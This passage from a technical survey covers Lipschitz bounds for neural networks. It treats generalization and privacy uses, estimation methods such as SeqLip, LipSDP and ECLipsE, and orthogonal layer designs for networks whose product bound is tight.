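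The factor e is larger than necessary for changes this small. Adding up the ten steps with the actual 1% gives 1.01¹⁰ − 1, or about 0.105, for layers of norm 1, and 107 for layers of norm 2. Some networks reach these limits. If every layer is the identity matrix and the input has no negative entries, scaling each layer by 1.01 moves the output by the full 0.105. If every layer is twice the identity, the output moves by 107, but its original length was 1,024, so the relative change is still about 10%. The bound becomes uninformative when a network's real outputs are far shorter than the product of its norms allows, as they usually are after ordinary training.

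### Predicting errors on new examples

Neyshabur and colleagues wanted the lemma in order to bound a network's generalization gap, the difference between its error rates on new examples and on the training examples. Theorists had long bounded this gap by counting weights, but large networks can fit even randomly chosen labels, so the number of weights cannot explain why they do well on new examples when the labels are real.

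Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, used the product bound instead. They proved that, with high probability, the error rate on new examples is at most the share of training examples with a margin below γ, plus a term that grows roughly as

B · R / (γ√n),

where n is the number of training examples, B limits their length and γ can be any positive number. R is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants times a correction for how far the weights lie from fixed reference matrices, such as zero. Apart from the correction, the term depends on the same ratio of margin to Lipschitz bound as the certified radius does.

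The proof replaces each possible network with a nearby member of a finite list whose outputs on the training examples are almost the same. The error from replacing one layer can grow by the product of the later layers' norms, so a smaller product allows a shorter list, which leaves less room to fit the training examples by luck. Neyshabur and colleagues reached a similar bound by adding random noise to the weights. Their lemma shows how much noise the predictions can tolerate, and a network that tolerates a lot of noise cannot store much detail about its training examples. They say that an improved version of Bartlett and colleagues' bound is strictly better than their own.

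These generalization bounds are usually too large to be informative, since an error rate can never exceed 1. For a network with ten layers of 100 units, spectral norms of 1, inputs of length 1, a margin of 1 and 50,000 training examples, the main term in Neyshabur and colleagues' theorem is about 3.7, even if each weight matrix has the smallest possible Frobenius norm. The full bound also multiplies this term by a constant well above 1.

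A bound that is too large could still rank networks correctly, and the first evidence was encouraging. Bartlett and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet on small photographs, once with the true labels and once with random ones. The product of spectral norms closely followed the generalization gap. The product kept growing after the gap levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed this growth.

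A broader test found the opposite. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and compared over 40 measures with the networks' generalization gaps. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when a measure ranks the networks in the same order as their gaps and −1 when it reverses the order. The spectral measure scored −0.54 across 2,187 of the networks and did worst, at −0.91, when only depth varied. Deeper networks in the collection had smaller gaps, but their products of layer norms had more factors. Measures of how much the training error rises when the weights change did best, with one scoring 0.48.

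*Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin* (2022) controlled the margin, divided by a spectral measure, in the networks being compared, rather than only measuring correlations. This quantity rose with the error on new examples in some cases and fell in others, so it cannot determine that error by itself. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, showed how unstable such measures can be. They trained a 50-layer residual network on pictures of clothing and tracked its path norm, which combines the products of weights along every path through the network. Switching the optimizer from stochastic gradient descent to Adam at the same learning rate cut the path norm from about 100,000 to about 0.1, but the test error hardly changed.

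*Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes norm-based bounds as generally vacuous and sometimes negatively correlated with generalization. Theorists still use the 2017 lemma, however. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) lists extensions to adversarial inputs and to networks that process graphs, but also questions whether such proofs need the lemma.

Limiting the constant during training differs from using it to rank finished networks. Gouk and colleagues capped each layer's norm and found that the gap between training and test error was very small with a small cap and widened as they raised it. This is good evidence that the constant affects the gap. However, a small gap does not guarantee low error, because a constant function has almost no gap but high error on both sets.

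### Rounding weights to fewer bits

Quantization stores weights with fewer bits, which saves memory and computing time. The rounding changes each weight slightly, so the perturbation lemma applies directly. Newhouse and colleagues list quantization, stable training and privacy as uses for bounds on how much a change in the weights can change the output.

Suppose each of ten layers has a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix of random, normally distributed weights with spectral norm 1. Nearly all the weights lie between −0.08 and 0.08. Storing this range in 8 bits leaves gaps of about 0.0006 between neighbouring values, so rounding moves each weight by at most 0.0003. If all million errors had this size and the same sign, their spectral norm would be 0.31, far beyond the 10% that the lemma allows for ten layers. Real rounding errors have mixed signs and largely cancel, so their spectral norm is only about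 0.011. This norm can be computed exactly after rounding, so a guarantee can use it instead of 0.31.

The table repeats the calculation for fewer bits. The last column uses the layer-by-layer sum (1 + r)¹⁰ − 1, where r is the relative change per layer, because the lemma does not cover the 4-bit case.

| Bits per weight | Change per layer | Largest change in output, input of length 1 |
|---|---|---|
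| 8 | 1.1% | 0.12 |
| 6 | 4.6% | 0.57 |
| 4 | 19% | 4.8 |

The original output has length at most 1, so the 4-bit guarantee is useless even in this favourable case. If the layers had norm 2, every entry in the last column would be 1,024 times larger.

Rounding also affects the signals that pass between layers, and with a fixed number of bits, a wider range of signals means coarser rounding. Newhouse and colleagues compared two language models with 145 million weights on the same batch of text. The largest value inside the ordinary model was 148,480, while the largest inside the model with limited weight norms was 160. If 8 bits are spread evenly from the negative to the positive of each largest value, the steps are about 1,165 and 1.25. Newhouse and colleagues suggest that models with limited weight norms may suit low-precision arithmetic. Their evidence is a measurement on one batch, since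 the proved bound for the model with limited norms is far too large to guarantee anything about rounding.

### Training on private data

Differential privacy limits what a trained network can reveal about any one training example. Adding or removing one example may change the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. The usual method computes a separate gradient for each example, shortens ("clips") any gradient longer than a chosen limit, averages them and adds random noise in proportion to that limit. Computing separate gradients takes time and memory, and clipping biases the direction of the average gradient.

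*DP-SGD Without Clipping* (Béthune, Masséna and colleagues, 2023) replaced clipping with a proved limit on the gradient. A layer's output is bilinear in its weights and its input, so the norm of the gradient for its weights is at most the product of the norm of the layer's input, the Lipschitz constants of all later layers, and the Lipschitz constant of the loss. These are the same factors as in the perturbation lemma. The algorithm computes them in one forward and one backward pass, using only a few numbers per layer. After each training step, it adjusts the weights so that every layer's norm stays within its limit.

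The method works only if the limit on the layers' norms is well chosen. For example, a network might have ten layers without biases, inputs of length 1 and the standard classification loss, whose gradient with respect to the scores has length at most √2. If every layer has norm 1, the gradient for all the weights together has length at most √20, or about 4.5. If every layer has norm 2, this bound is 512 times larger, at about 2,290, and the noise grows by the same factor. If the norms are well below 1, the signal fades as it passes through the layers and the network can barely learn.

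Even with norms of 1, real gradients may be much shorter than the limit, and so much smaller than the noise. Béthune and colleagues therefore prefer layers that preserve the length of gradients. They also clip the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores, which has far fewer entries than the gradient with respect to the weights.

They compared the two methods on nine tabular datasets, using a score on which guessing gets 50 and perfect detection gets 100. The new method scored higher on two datasets, equal on one and lower on six. It lost by one point or less on five of those six, and scored 82.2 against 90.0 on the other. Its largest gain, 75.1 against 66.8, came on the smallest dataset, which has 1,187 records. It also ran faster and used less memory on image networks with up to 2 million weights, because the time and memory needed to limit the norms do not grow with the number of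 examples per step.

The privacy levels that Béthune and colleagues report have some caveats. They shuffled the data but calculated ε as if they had drawn each batch at random, a common practice in the field. They also didn't count the privacy lost by trying many training settings. And they used power iteration to limit the norms, so if it underestimated a norm, they would have added too little noise for the privacy they report.

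## 2018 onward: how far the product overstates, and what tighter estimates cost

Certified radii and privacy guarantees weaken in proportion to the Lipschitz bound used to derive them, and the product of layer constants can be far above the network's true constant. In 2018 Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the true constant exactly is intractable in general, so later work has looked for bounds that are tighter than the product and still practical to compute.

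### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

In a network that adds up n ReLU units, each applied to its own weighted sum of the inputs, a unit is on when its weighted sum is positive and off when it is negative. Each unit that is on adds its weight vector to the network's slope, and units that are off add nothing. The Lipschitz constant ℓ is therefore the greatest length that a sum of switched-on units' weight vectors can have. For two units with weight vectors (3, 0) and (−2, 1), the possible lengths are 3 (only the first unit on), 2.24 (only the second) and 1.41 (both), so ℓ = 3.

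With n units there are 2ⁿ on-off patterns, about a million for 20 units and about 10³⁰ for 100. Scaman and Virmaux showed that a fast general shortcut is very unlikely, because computing ℓ in the Euclidean norm is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with two weight matrices. A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. Their proof lets each unit's slope σ be any number from 0 to 1. The squared length of the summed vector is then a convex quadratic function of the slopes, so it is largest at a corner of the cube, where every slope is 0 or 1, as in ReLU. If the weight vectors are also linearly independent, each pattern occurs for some input, so finding ℓ is the same task as maximising a convex quadratic function over a cube, which was already known to be NP-hard.

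This result is about the worst case. It does not rule out good upper bounds, or exact answers for small networks.

### AutoLip and SeqLip

AutoLip, Scaman and Virmaux's program for applying the combination rules to any graph of operations, gives the product bound for a chain of layers. AutoLip's bound is exact when the worst cases of all the operations can occur together. For ln(1 + e^(x/2)) + |x/2 − ω sin x| with ω positive, it adds 1/2 for the first term and 1/2 + ω for the second, giving 1 + ω. This is the true constant, because the first term's slope approaches 1/2 as x grows while the second's reaches 1/2 + ω in every cycle of the sine.

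In deep networks the worst cases rarely coincide, and SeqLip, which Scaman and Virmaux designed for chains, takes account of this. The derivative of a chain at any input is

W_K D_(K−1) W_(K−1) ⋯ D₁ W₁,

where each D is a diagonal matrix of the activations' slopes at that input. SeqLip lets every slope be any number from 0 to 1, whether or not an input produces that combination. This can only raise the maximum, so the result is still an upper bound.

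The matrices W₁ = diag(10, 0.1) and W₂ = diag(0.1, 10) have a product bound of 100. SeqLip maximises the norm of W₂ diag(σ₁, σ₂) W₁, which equals diag(σ₁, σ₂). This norm is at most 1, so SeqLip returns the true constant, 1.

For longer chains, maximising over all the slopes together takes too much computation, so SeqLip maximises over each activation layer's slopes separately and multiplies the results. It first factors every weight matrix into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation. The activation layers on either side of a matrix each get the square root of its stretch, except that the first and last matrices have only one neighbouring activation layer, which gets the whole stretch. The bound accounts for misalignment between neighbouring weight matrices but not between more distant ones. For example, putting an identity matrix and a second ReLU between W₁ and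 W₂ doesn't change the function the network computes, but each activation layer then contributes a factor of 10, and the bound is 100 again.

Scaman and Virmaux calculated how much SeqLip could lower the product bound in an ideal case, where each matrix stretches strongly in only one direction and these directions are random. The activation layer between two matrices best aligns the first matrix's output with the direction the second stretches most when it passes only the entries where the two directions agree in sign. In wide layers this leaves an overlap of 1/π, or about 0.32. Five weight matrices have four activation layers between them, so the bound falls by a factor of π⁴, about 97.

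### Measured gaps

The slope at any input is a lower bound on ℓ, so searching for steep slopes complements an upper bound. The table gives both kinds of bound for networks that Scaman and Virmaux trained. The fully connected networks have two inputs and 20 units per layer, and the convolutional ones classify MNIST images of handwritten digits.

| Network | Layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Steepest slope found |
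|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 4 | 33 | 21 | 6.6 |
| Fully connected | 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| Fully connected | 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17 |
| Convolutional | 4 | 174 | 86 | 26 |
| Convolutional | 7 | 12,141 | 3,629 | 44 |
| Convolutional | 10 | 4,500,000 | 820,000 | 108 |

With only two inputs, a fine grid covers the region well, so the last column should be close to the true constant for the fully connected networks. The product overstates that constant by a factor of about 5 at four layers and about 1,100 at ten. The gap widened because the product grew almost 600-fold while the steepest slope less than tripled. Using Frobenius norms instead of spectral norms would have made the ten-layer bound 7.3 million.

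A grid is impossible for images with hundreds of pixels, so Scaman and Virmaux used simulated annealing, a random search that gradually becomes more selective. On the ten-layer fully connected network, annealing found a slope of 5.8 while the grid found 17, so the lower bounds for the convolutional networks are probably also too low.

The SeqLip values for convolutional networks are estimates, not proved bounds. Trying every on-off pattern is feasible only up to about 20 units per layer. For wider layers, Scaman and Virmaux searched for the maximum by gradient ascent and kept only the 200 largest singular values of each matrix. Gradient ascent came within 1% of the exact maximum wherever they could check, but it can miss the maximum.

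For AlexNet, this procedure reduced the product from 36 million to 5.5 million. Szegedy and colleagues' bounds imply a different starting figure because their weights were different. With the correct constants for max pooling, the 36 million would be about 290 million. Misalignment between neighbouring layers explains a factor of about 7, and Scaman and Virmaux left open how much of the remaining 5.5 million is real sensitivity.

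### LipSDP: one condition for the whole network

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced LipSDP, which covers all the layers at once. It compares two arbitrary inputs. For one hidden unit, let Δv be the difference between its two weighted sums and Δz the difference between its two outputs. If the activation's slope is always between 0 and 1, Δz has the same sign as Δv and is no larger, so

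Δz(Δv − Δz) ≥ 0.

If the activation function's slopes lie between α and β, then (Δz − αΔv)(βΔv − Δz) ≥ 0 for every pair of inputs, where Δv is the difference between the inputs and Δz is the difference between the outputs. The rest of the argument uses this inequality in place of the activation function.

LipSDP multiplies each unit's inequality by a number λ ≥ 0, called a multiplier, and adds the results. Write Δx for the difference between the inputs and Δf for the difference between the outputs. Suppose that, for some number ρ,

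ρ‖Δx‖² − ‖Δf‖² − 2 Σ λₖ Δzₖ(Δvₖ − Δzₖ) ≥ 0

whatever values Δx and the Δz take. The sum is never negative, so ‖Δf‖² is at most ρ‖Δx‖², and √ρ is a Lipschitz bound for the network.

The condition can be checked because each Δv is a linear function of the changes in the previous layer, and Δf is a linear function of the changes in the last hidden layer. The left side is therefore a quadratic expression in Δx and all the Δz, described by a single symmetric matrix. The expression is never negative exactly when that matrix has no negative eigenvalue. Finding the multipliers that allow the smallest ρ is a semidefinite program, a kind of optimization problem that standard software solves.

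In the diagonal example, the multipliers 0.01 and 100 with ρ = 1 turn the left side into

(Δx₁ − 0.1Δz₁)² + (Δx₂ − 10Δz₂)²,

which is never negative, so the constant is at most 1. LipSDP still gives 1 after the extra identity matrix and ReLU that defeat SeqLip.

LipSDP-Neuron has one multiplier for each unit. LipSDP-Layer has one for each layer, which makes it faster but looser. In the diagonal example, LipSDP-Layer makes the two units share a multiplier, and its best bound is about 50. Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed LipSDP-Network, which adds inequalities for pairs of units and which they described as the most accurate version. These inequalities do not always hold. If the weighted sums of two ReLU units both rise by 1 while one unit stays on and the other stays off, the difference between the Δv is 0 and the difference between the Δz is 1. The inequality for the pair would then require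 1 × (0 − 1) ≥ 0. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, cite a published counterexample and compare their results only with LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer.

Fazlyab and colleagues reported that their bounds for MNIST classifiers almost coincided with the true constant. They compared the bounds with the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they took as a lower bound on ℓ, but this norm can exceed ℓ in ReLU networks. For example, the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x and has ℓ = 1, but its weight matrices multiply to 2. The comparison therefore doesn't show how close the bounds are to the true constant, although LipSDP-Neuron did give lower values than SeqLip on the same networks.

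The tighter estimates take more computation because the matrix has a row for every input and every hidden unit. For n layers of m units, Xu and Sivaranjani put the solver's work at about n⁴m⁴, so doubling either the depth or the width multiplies it by 16. Fazlyab and colleagues needed 5 seconds for one hidden layer of 500 units and 12 minutes for one of 3,000. They also handled 500 layers of 100 units in 12 minutes by cutting the network into blocks of five layers and multiplying the blocks' bounds, which ignores any misalignment between neighboring blocks.

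### ECLipsE: one small problem per layer

Each unit's inequality involves only its own layer and the one before, so most of LipSDP's large matrix is zero. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses this pattern to replace the condition on that matrix with an equivalent set of conditions on smaller matrices. The method has a setting, τ, for tightening the estimates further, but according to Xu and Sivaranjani the bounds are valid only when τ = 0.

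ECLipsE goes through the layers in order, much as one solves linear equations by eliminating one variable at a time. It starts with M₀ = I, the identity matrix, and computes

Mᵢ = Λᵢ − ¼ Λᵢ Wᵢ Mᵢ₋₁⁻¹ Wᵢᵀ Λᵢ,

where Λᵢ is the diagonal matrix of layer i's multipliers. For activations with slopes between 0 and 1, LipSDP's condition holds exactly when every Mᵢ has only positive eigenvalues and the last one is large enough for the chosen bound. Each Mᵢ is only as large as one layer but carries everything the later layers need from the earlier ones. If W is the network's last weight matrix and M the last matrix in the sequence, the final bound is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of W M⁻¹ Wᵀ.

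The split does not loosen the bound, but the choice of multipliers can. ECLipsE chooses each layer's multipliers with a small semidefinite program that takes into account only the next weight matrix, and never revises them. ECLipsE-Fast uses a formula for a single multiplier per layer and needs no solver. On the diagonal example, ECLipsE gives a bound of 1 and ECLipsE-Fast gives about 71. The computation scales as nm⁴ for ECLipsE and nm³ for ECLipsE-Fast, down from n⁴m⁴.

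Xu and Sivaranjani tested these methods on a laptop, using ReLU networks with random weights. The table gives each bound with its computing time.

| Network | Product | LipSDP-Neuron | ECLipsE | LipSDP-Layer | ECLipsE-Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 layers of 80 units | 4.02 | 3.08 (303 s) | 3.08 (28 s) | 3.53 (125 s) | 3.54 (0.05 s) |
| 50 layers of 40 units | 261 | 137 (499 s) | 137 (28 s) | 190 (216 s) | 192 (0.04 s) |
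| 100 layers of 100 units | 95 | over 15 min | 58 (189 s) | over 15 min | 75 (0.2 s) |

ECLipsE gives almost the same bounds as LipSDP-Neuron in much less time, but neither is dramatically better than the product. Their advantage shrinks as layers get wider. In 50-layer networks, ECLipsE's bound was 38% of the product with 20 units per layer, 72% with 100 and 77% with 200. At 1,000 units only ECLipsE-Fast finished, and its bound was 91% of the product. The tests include no lower bounds from search, so they do not show whether the product is close to the true Lipschitz constant for wide random networks or whether all these methods are loose.

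CPLip, an earlier method by Combettes and Pesquet, gave the lowest values on every network it could handle, but these are almost exactly half of LipSDP-Layer's in every case, which suggests the code is missing a factor of two. Fazlyab and colleagues had found CPLip looser than LipSDP-Neuron.

### Bounds around a single input

A global Lipschitz constant has to cover the steepest slope anywhere, but certifying a model's prediction for one photograph only requires a bound for a small ball around it. Many ReLU units never switch inside such a ball, so their slopes are fixed at 0 or 1. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) extended their method to use these fixed slopes in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*.

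The algorithm first runs the centre of the ball through the network to get each unit's weighted sum. At each layer, it uses the matrix carried forward from earlier layers to bound how fast each weighted sum can change with the input. Suppose a unit's sum is 3 at the centre and changes by at most 20 times the distance the input moves. Within a radius of 0.1 the sum stays between 1 and 5, so the unit is always on and its slope is 1. Within a radius of 0.2 it can range from −1 to 7, so the slope could be 0 or 1. The algorithm puts these narrower slope limits into the LipSDP inequalities and moves on to the next layer. If every unit in a layer has a fixed slope, the layer is linear inside the ball, and the algorithm merges it into the next weight matrix without loss.

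On very small balls, a local bound can be far tighter than the product bound. Xu and Sivaranjani tested a network with five inputs and 30 layers of 128 leaky ReLU units, which have slope 1 for positive sums and 0.01 for negative ones. The product bound was 3.07 × 10¹⁰. The slope at the centre, which is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant over any ball around it, was 0.0015. With the most accurate version of their algorithm, the local bound, which holds only inside its ball, dropped sharply once the radius shrank to 1/25. At the smallest radii it came close to 0.0015, so the product overstates sensitivity near this point by a factor of about 2 × 10¹³.

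For certification, the ball has to be at least as large as the radius it is meant to certify, and larger balls leave more units undecided. Xu and Sivaranjani computed local bounds for an MNIST classifier with three hidden layers of 128 units, trained with a penalty on its slopes. Its product bound was 236. They used balls around 20 images, with radii from 1/2 down to 1/256, and the average certified radius was 6.14 times the one from the product. This gain is useful but much smaller than the factor for the random network. The classifier also had lower local bounds than an ordinarily trained one, and attacks of every size tested fooled it less often.

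Some methods compute the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks exactly. Xu and Sivaranjani cite one that uses mixed-integer programming to search over the units' on-off patterns, and another that repeatedly divides the region into smaller pieces. The number of patterns can double with each unit that can be either on or off within the region, so the hardness result still applies to large regions.

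### What remains too large

The networks in these tests are small by current standards. The largest in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* had 70 layers of up to 120 units. In Xu and Sivaranjani's 2024 tests, ECLipsE could not finish a 50-layer network with 300 units per layer in 30 minutes, while ECLipsE-Fast took 16 seconds on one with 1,000 units per layer.

Width is the main obstacle. These methods can treat a convolutional layer as a fully connected one by writing out its matrix, but the 64-channel layer in the earlier example is then 65,536 units wide. If ECLipsE-Fast's running time grows with the cube of the width, that layer would take about a day on the same laptop. ECLipsE's running time grows with the fourth power, so it would take about 10,000 years.

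Xu and Sivaranjani left versions designed for convolutional and residual networks to future work. GLipSDP, a program by Pauli and colleagues, handles depth well, but in the 2025 tests on 60-layer networks it failed beyond 60 units per layer. All of these methods also require activations that act on one number at a time, which rules out self-attention. As of 2026, they therefore still can't handle large image classifiers or language models. At that size, researchers mostly use the product of layer constants, and some have redesigned the layers so that the product is close to the network's true constant.

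## 2017 onward: networks whose product bound is tight

Designers can build a network whose layer constants multiply to nearly its true constant, instead of computing a better bound for an existing network. Since 2017 they have done this mainly with orthogonal weight matrices. A square matrix Q is orthogonal if QᵀQ = I. It preserves every length, because ‖Qx‖² = xᵀQᵀQx = ‖x‖², so all its singular values are 1. Since it stretches every direction equally, it doesn't matter how one layer's directions line up with the next layer's. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so for a chain of a hundred such layers, the product bound and the true constant are both 1.

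Rectangular matrices can also have singular values that all equal 1. Such a matrix preserves length if it has at least as many outputs as inputs, but otherwise it maps some directions to zero.

If every layer, including the activations, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the whole network is 1-Lipschitz. Its certified radius is then the margin divided by √2, which takes one run of the network to compute.

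### A penalty, then a division

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, pushed weight matrices toward orthogonality with a penalty that grows as WWᵀ moves away from the identity matrix. Minimising the penalty fully after every training step would have been expensive, so they took one small step on it:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

This step changes each singular value σ to σ + βσ(1 − σ²), which raises values below 1 and lowers values above 1. With the paper's β of 0.0003, a singular value of 1.1 falls by only 0.00007 per step, and the next ordinary training step can raise it again. The singular values did end up close to 1, but the method does not certify a Lipschitz bound for the network, because it did not prevent them from exceeding 1 and the last layer had only a general penalty on large weights.

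Parseval training made the networks more robust to adversarial attacks. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a one-step attack changed each image by about 1% of its Euclidean norm. The Parseval network classified 55.4% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 44.6% for an ordinary network. It was also slightly more accurate on unaltered images, at 80.7% against 79.7%.

In *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) divided each weight matrix by an estimate of its spectral norm. They did this to stabilise training in which one network generates images while a second learns to tell them from real ones. The division takes little compute, but it controls only the largest singular value. For example, it turns W₁ = diag(10, 0.1) and W₂ = diag(0.1, 10) into diag(1, 0.01) and diag(0.01, 1). The product bound falls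 from 100 to 1, but the true constant falls from 1 to 0.01, so the bound is still 100 times too large.

Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, measured the slack in the product bound by training networks to fit the line y = 50x. A network with a tight bound should fit it once the bound reaches 50. A spectrally normalised network needed a bound of about 100. Their design, which sets the whole network's Lipschitz constant directly, succeeded at 50, but it has to solve an optimization problem for every input.

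### Why ReLU wastes the allowance

Orthogonal weights alone do not make the product bound tight, because the activations can still shrink the signal. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) studied networks with one output, weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1, and an elementwise, non-decreasing, 1-Lipschitz activation. They proved that such a network is linear if its gradient has Euclidean norm 1 almost everywhere.

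The gradient at an input is a product of the weight matrices and the activations' derivatives. None of these factors can lengthen the gradient, so it has length 1 only if none of them shortens it. A ReLU unit that is off sets its entry to zero, which shortens the gradient unless that entry was already zero. Every unit that affects the output must therefore always be on, and a ReLU that is always on acts as the identity.

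The absolute value function, which has ℓ = 1, is an example of this loss. A ReLU network can compute it as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first weight matrix is the column (1, −1) and the last is the row (1, 1). Each has spectral norm √2, so the product bound is 2. Dividing both matrices by √2 to meet the constraint leaves |x|/2, whose slope is half what the constraint allows.

Anil and colleagues replaced ReLU with GroupSort, which splits a layer's numbers into groups and sorts each group. Sorting only reorders the numbers, so it preserves the length of the slope. With groups of two, called MaxMin, the network can compute |x| exactly:

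1. The first matrix turns x into (x, −x)/√2.
2. Sorting gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2.
3. The last matrix, the row (1, −1)/√2, gives |x|.

Both matrices now have norm 1. The absolute value works equally well as an activation, since its slope is always 1 or −1. Rotating a pair (a, b) by 45 degrees gives (a − b, a + b)/√2. Taking the absolute value of the first entry and rotating back then gives the larger and the smaller of a and b. Pair sorting and the absolute value can therefore each reproduce the other when combined with orthogonal matrices.

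The choice of activation function made a large difference in experiments. In one test, the best 1-Lipschitz function was a cone with slope 1 over 128 inputs, and a perfect network would have scored 1. With three layers, ReLU scored 0.51, MaxMin 0.87 and sorting the whole layer 1.00. With seven layers, ReLU scored 0.60 and MaxMin 0.95. Anil and colleagues also trained digit classifiers with a product bound of 10. The steepest slope of the ReLU networks was closer to 8, while the GroupSort networks came much nearer to the bound. Under the tightest constraints, about 10% of the ReLU units were on for every training image and so added no nonlinearity.

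They also proved that GroupSort networks whose weights are constrained in the ∞-norm can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output on a closed and bounded set. They left the Euclidean case open, and according to Brau and colleagues, such results are still known only for functions with one output.

ReLU can recover its full range inside a residual block. For example, x − 2ReLU(x) equals −|x|. A 2022 layer called CPL generalises this to

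x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b).

The sum rule bounds its constant by 1 + 2 = 3, but the true constant is at most 1. The subtracted term is a gradient-descent step on a convex function whose smoothness constant L is at most ‖W‖², and a step of size at most 2/L never moves two points further apart. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that residual ReLU networks of this general kind can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output.

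### Formulas that always give an orthogonal matrix

Anil and colleagues kept their matrices close to orthogonal by repeating the update W ← W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)). This is the Parseval step with β = ½, which is large enough that a few rounds suffice. For example, four rounds take a singular value from 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999. They ran two or three rounds at each training step and at least 15 at the end. The optimizer adjusts an unrestricted matrix, and the network uses the nearly orthogonal matrix these rounds produce from it.

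The Cayley transform needs no repetition. It starts with any square matrix B, forms A = B − Bᵀ, and computes

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

A is skew-symmetric (Aᵀ = −A), which makes Q orthogonal. Suppose B has rows (3, 2) and (1.5, 7). Then A has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), and Q has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Each column of Q has length √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, and the columns are perpendicular. Q rotates the plane by about 53 degrees. It depends only on the difference between B's two off-diagonal entries, because a rotation of the plane has only one parameter, its angle.

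If the off-diagonal entries of A are a and −a, the rotation angle is 2 arctan(a), which approaches 180 degrees as a grows but never reaches it. The Cayley transform also never produces a reflection such as diag(1, −1). A 180-degree rotation and a reflection both have an eigenvalue of −1, which the formula excludes for matrices of any size.

The matrix exponential, exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + ⋯, also turns a skew-symmetric matrix into an orthogonal one. In the 2×2 case it rotates by a radians, so it can reach 180 degrees, although it still gives no reflections. A program has to stop the series somewhere, and stopping early leaves a matrix that is not exactly orthogonal. In the 2×2 case, keeping only I + A + A²/2 lengthens every vector by a factor of √(1 + a⁴/4). For a = 0.5 the increase is 0.8% per layer, or about 17% over 20 layers.

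All these formulas are part of the network, so training has to evaluate and differentiate them at every step. Dense layers don't need this computation after training, because the program can store the finished matrix.

### Why convolutions are harder

The matrix of a convolution has to be orthogonal and also repeat the same few weights. Making the flattened filters orthogonal is not enough, because the norm of the matrix they form can be smaller than the layer's ℓ. Cisse and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the output of a one-dimensional filter by the square root of its width. This keeps the bound valid but can shrink the signal much more than necessary. For example, the filter (0, 1, 0) passes its input on unchanged, but after the division it shrinks every signal to 58% of its length, and ten such layers shrink it to 0.4%.

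With a single channel, length-preserving filters can do almost nothing. A filter with weights a and b that moves along a row of values xᵢ, wrapping around at the ends, produces an output with squared length

(a² + b²)‖x‖² + 2ab Σ xᵢxᵢ₋₁.

This equals ‖x‖² for every x only if a² + b² = 1 and ab = 0. One weight is then 1 or −1 and the other is 0, so the filter only shifts the row and may flip its sign. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) state the same result in *LipNeXt* for square filters of any size. The result holds when the filter is small compared with the image, as it is in practice, but can fail for larger filters. For example, the filter (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves length on a row of three values.

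Many channels allow far more possibilities, because the filters can mix the channels at each frequency. A convolution with wrap-around preserves length exactly when the mixing matrix at every frequency does. Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, therefore took the Fourier transform of the filters, applied the Cayley transform to the matrix at each frequency, and transformed the result back. For 64 channels on a 32-by-32 grid, this means inverting 1,024 matrices of size 64 by 64 at every training step. The resulting filter can be as large as the image, so the layer needs Fourier transforms even after training. The method also can't handle a stride of 2 directly, because skipping positions discards information. Trockman and Kolter instead rearranged each 2×2 block of positions into four channels.

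*Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* builds small orthogonal filters from simpler orthogonal pieces, and proves that the set of all such filters consists of many disconnected parts. Gradient training moves in small steps, so it never leaves the part where it started. Dense orthogonal matrices form two parts, rotations and reflections, while one-dimensional filters of width 3 with 64 channels form 258, and 2×2 filters with 64 channels form at least 8,450.

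### LipNeXt: updates that stay orthogonal

Hu and colleagues put the constraint into the optimizer and removed convolutions altogether. Each weight matrix W in LipNeXt starts out orthogonal. If G is the gradient of the loss and η the step size, the update in its basic form is

W ← W exp(A), with A = −η(WᵀG − GᵀW)/2.

A is skew-symmetric, so exp(A) and the new W are orthogonal. If W is a 2×2 rotation, each update changes its angle slightly. An ordinary step would make W non-orthogonal. For example, adding 0.01 to the top left entry of the rotation with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) gives its first column a length of 1.006 instead of 1.

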